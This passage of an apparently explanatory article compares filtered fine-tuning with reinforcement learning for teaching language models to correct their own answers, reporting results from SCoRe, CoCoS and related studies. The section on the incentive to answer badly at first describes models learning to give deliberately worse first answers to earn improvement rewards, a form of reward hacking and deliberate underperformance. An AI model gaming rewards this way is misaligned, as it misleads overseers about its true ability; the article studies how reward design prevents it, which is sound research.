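| Version | First answer right | Revision right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
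| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| No improvement bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |
| Filtered fine-tuning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | 2.2 |
| No first answers from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | 0.2 |
| Trained on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The fourth row compares filtering with reinforcement learning most directly, because both versions start from the same first-stage model. Filtering produced half the gain that reinforcement learning did, and its final accuracy was 6 percentage points lower, a difference of 30 problems.

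The smaller differences in gain are less certain. The full method repaired 29 answers and spoiled 7, a net gain of 22 problems with a standard error of about 6. Removing the bonus reduced the gain to 13 and removing the first stage reduced it to 11, so chance could account for part of either drop. Removing the current model's own first answers had a much larger effect, reducing the net gain to one problem.

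Kumar and colleagues also tried SCoRe on Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, using three attempts. After an extended first stage, the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 16.6% on the first attempt to 23.2% on the third. After the second stage, it scored 23.0% on the first attempt and 24.0% on the third. The second stage made the model better overall, but mostly by improving its first answer, and the gain from the first attempt to the third shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0.

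### The incentive to answer badly at first

An improvement bonus rewards the gap between two answers, and a model can widen that gap by doing worse on the first one. Whether training encourages this depends on how much credit the first answer gets for later rewards. Reinforcement learning often includes later rewards in an action's return, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the first answer, this gives

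r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

The weight on r₁ turns negative when γα > 1, which for α = 10 means any γ above 0.1. At γ = 0.8 the return is −7r₁ + 8.8r₂, so two right answers earn 1.8, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 8.8. A model that could solve the problem on the first attempt would earn more on average by answering wrongly first, as long as its second answer was right more than about 20% of the time.

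SCoRe uses γ = 0, so the first answer's return is just r₁ and a bad first answer gets no extra reward. Kumar and colleagues also tested γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model still collapsed into not correcting. At those settings the return is 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂, which is 1.8 for two right answers and only 1.6 for a correction, so the result doesn't show that the model deliberately gave bad first answers.

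Evidence of the problem comes from Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*. Their method, CoCoS, gives the whole dialogue a single reward:

(r₂ − r₁) + λr₁ = r₂ − (1 − λ)r₁

The paper also calls λ a discount factor, but it sets how much the first answer counts instead of discounting later rewards. At λ = 0, where only the difference counted, the model often learned to lower r₁ to increase that difference. At λ = 1, where only the revision counted, the model did not learn to correct itself. The paper uses λ = 0.5.

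At λ = 0.5 the weight on r₁ is still negative, yet the method didn't drive first answers down. The likely reason is that a right first answer usually leads to a right revision. Suppose the model keeps right answers with probability k and repairs wrong ones with probability c. With right-or-wrong scores, the expected reward is k − (1 − λ) after a right first answer and c after a wrong one, so answering correctly at first pays when

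k − c > 1 − λ

The CoCoS version of Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 96% of its right answers and repaired 20% of its wrong ones. This difference of 0.76 is large enough for the reward to favor a right first answer at λ = 0.5, but not at λ = 0. However, a model could repair a deliberate mistake more easily than a real one, so λ = 0.5 weakens the incentive to underperform without removing it.

Filtering can also make first answers worse, because without loss masking the model learns to imitate the flawed ones. If the process repeats, poor first answers make it easier for dialogues to pass the filter, and training on those dialogues makes poor first answers more common. For a single small update on the current model's own dialogues, training on the filtered dialogues without masking is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing the filter and 0 for failing. Loss masking stops the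 model from directly imitating flawed first answers, much as setting γ = 0 stops a first answer from being rewarded for a later correction.

### Credit for each attempt

Some later methods reward only the part of the dialogue that diagnoses the mistake. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, only the reflection earns a reward. *ScRPO* (2025) collects a model's mistakes and has the model write an analysis and then a corrected solution for each. If the solution is right, only the analysis earns a reward.

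*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, starts by sampling several revisions of the same initial answer, then trains the model on the first and second answers together. It describes a fixed bonus whenever the second answer scores higher than the first. Like a filter that accepts any positive Δ, this bonus treats tiny and large improvements alike.

The opposite approach is to reward a failed attempt for helping a later one. *MURPHY* (2025) runs each failed program, gives the model the test feedback and has it write several revisions. It then gives the failed program the best or the average reward from the later attempts. This improved accuracy by up to 6 points over earlier methods for multi-turn training with test feedback, but it requires generating a tree of attempts, which *MURPHY* prunes to save computation.

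How much credit should the first attempt get? Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, derive an answer for dialogues in which the model learns after each attempt whether it succeeded and stops once it has. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p and the second repairs a failure with probability c, the chance of eventual success is

p + (1 − p)c

If p is the success rate of first answers and c is the share of failures that the second attempt repairs, a small increase in p raises final success by 1 − c times as much. When c is 80%, a 10-point improvement in first answers adds only 2 points to final success. Ildiz and colleagues therefore weight the first attempt's reward by an estimate of 1 − c. The weight can't be negative, so this rule never rewards a deliberate failure on the first attempt.

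Experiments on Qwen3-4B compared the calibrated weights with two alternatives. One rewarded every attempt in a successful dialogue, including a wrong first answer. The other rewarded each attempt for its own success, with equal weight, which favoured first answers. The calibrated weights gave the highest final success on MATH and mazes, mainly by improving second attempts. All three methods used the same sampling settings, but all were reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how well filtering would have worked. Dialogues also stopped at the first success, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

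### Small models and graded rewards

Cho and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Every method started from the same model, which they had first fine-tuned to write code that would run. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks:

| Training | First answer right | Revision right | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate |
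|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one- and two-turn examples | 44.2% | 44.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Separate corrector model | 43.8% | 48.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| ReVISE (fine-tuned to decide when to revise) | 34.6% | 41.2% | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the revision only | 46.4% | 48.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

CoCoS fixed about as many wrong answers as the separate corrector but broke fewer than a third as many correct ones. Reinforcement learning on the revision alone did no better than that corrector, so the reward mattered as well as the type of training.

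The method with the largest gain from first answer to revision didn't always produce the best final answers. With a DeepSeek coding model, training only the revision produced a gain of 19.0 points and a final accuracy of 55.4%. CoCoS gained only 12.2 points but reached 60.4%, because its first answers were better.

CoCoS scores a program by the fraction of tests it passes. On MBPP, revised answers reached 54.2% accuracy with this graded reward and 51.2% with a pass-or-fail reward, while first-answer accuracy was the same. On HumanEval, the graded reward raised the accuracy of both first and revised answers by 4.9 points, so the gain from revising didn't change.

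SCoRe's first stage failed on this Qwen model, with the reward falling to zero. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to revisions that barely differed from the first answers. Among wrong revisions, 93% were near-copies, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The penalty meant to keep the first answer from changing would then have kept the revision from changing too. Training no longer collapsed after they fine-tuned the model on dialogues that paired its own first answers with Gemini's second answers. The model's small size can't fully explain the failure, since the first stage worked on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

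### Filtering before reinforcement learning

That repair suggests using the two methods in sequence. Fine-tuning gets the model to attempt corrections, and reinforcement learning then teaches it which ones work. Xiong and colleagues do this with the dialogues they build in stages. They report that base models occasionally correct themselves, but that reinforcement learning on correctness alone does not reliably strengthen this behavior. After fine-tuning on the filtered dialogues, they reward only a correct final answer. Their stated objective takes the first answers from the original model, so the model being trained can't increase its reward by making its first answer worse. They could not compare their method with SCoRe, whose models and code are not public.

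Filtering can also be used to select starting points for reinforcement learning. In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) sample solutions to each problem and drop the problems on which the rewards hardly vary. If at least one solution to a remaining problem earned a high enough reward, they take opening lines from the best one and have the model write new endings, which they reward in the usual way. The model never has to imitate the stored solution. This method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on coding benchmarks, though the study did not use self-correction dialogues.

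Stored first answers could serve the same purpose in self-correction if the model is rewarded for new revisions of them. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues added first answers from the original model for the model to revise, and found this especially useful when data was limited. Their ablation suggests that these answers should supplement the current model's own first answers rather than replace them.

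### Training on a cleaned-up answer

Training a model to revise can make its answers long, with repeated checks and abandoned attempts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model rewrite each response as a solution without detours or reflection. They keep the rewrite only if it is shorter, properly finished and correct, and then fine-tune the model to produce it from the problem alone.

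This filter requires an improvement in length but sets an absolute threshold for correctness, so a response that was already right can pass. Such a response could never pass a filter that required correctness to improve. But the accepted text no longer shows how the model found a mistake, so a model can't learn correction from it by example.

Yin and colleagues use a second kind of training to teach correction. A copy of the model is given the correct solution and supplies probabilities for each next token, which the model learns to match in its own responses. They update the copy every round, because a frozen copy made the model more likely to stop after a wrong solution instead of reconsidering it. With Qwen3-8B, this training alone raised average accuracy on four mathematics competitions by 35.41 points over the frozen version. Adding the cleaned-up answers increased that gain only slightly,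 to 35.62 points, but cut the average response length by 7.8%.

### When filtering is still attractive

Filtering usually takes less compute. SCoRe's training on MATH ran for 3,000 steps with a batch size of 512, or about 1.5 million dialogues if each item in a batch was one dialogue. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 12,500 dialogues a round for their smaller model. The tasks and models differ too much for this to be a fair comparison of efficiency. Filtering also lets a developer try another threshold on dialogues that already have scores, by selecting and fine-tuning again. Trying another α requires a new training run with newly generated dialogues.

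Fine-tuning also avoids some of the instability that Cho and colleagues encountered, and it uses a fixed dataset that people can check before training. They can rescore a sample, find the padded revisions and remove them. In reinforcement learning, the data changes as the model does, so a check at the start may miss a fault that the model later learns to exploit.

Random scoring errors, on the other hand, do less harm to reinforcement learning than to filtering. If the errors average zero and don't depend on the answer, they make individual updates noisier but don't change the average update, whereas a threshold disproportionately keeps dialogues whose errors inflate Δ. Reinforcement learning loses this advantage when the errors are consistently biased, such as when long answers score too high, because each round of new samples can exploit the bias more thoroughly.

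Few of these studies compare the two approaches using equal amounts of training. Kumar and colleagues tried to give every method the same number of samples and gradient updates, which makes theirs the strongest evidence for rewarding improvement. But they scored answers only as right or wrong, so their filter had only one possible improvement threshold. Their results don't show how SCoRe would compare with filtering that uses a well-chosen threshold on a graded score.
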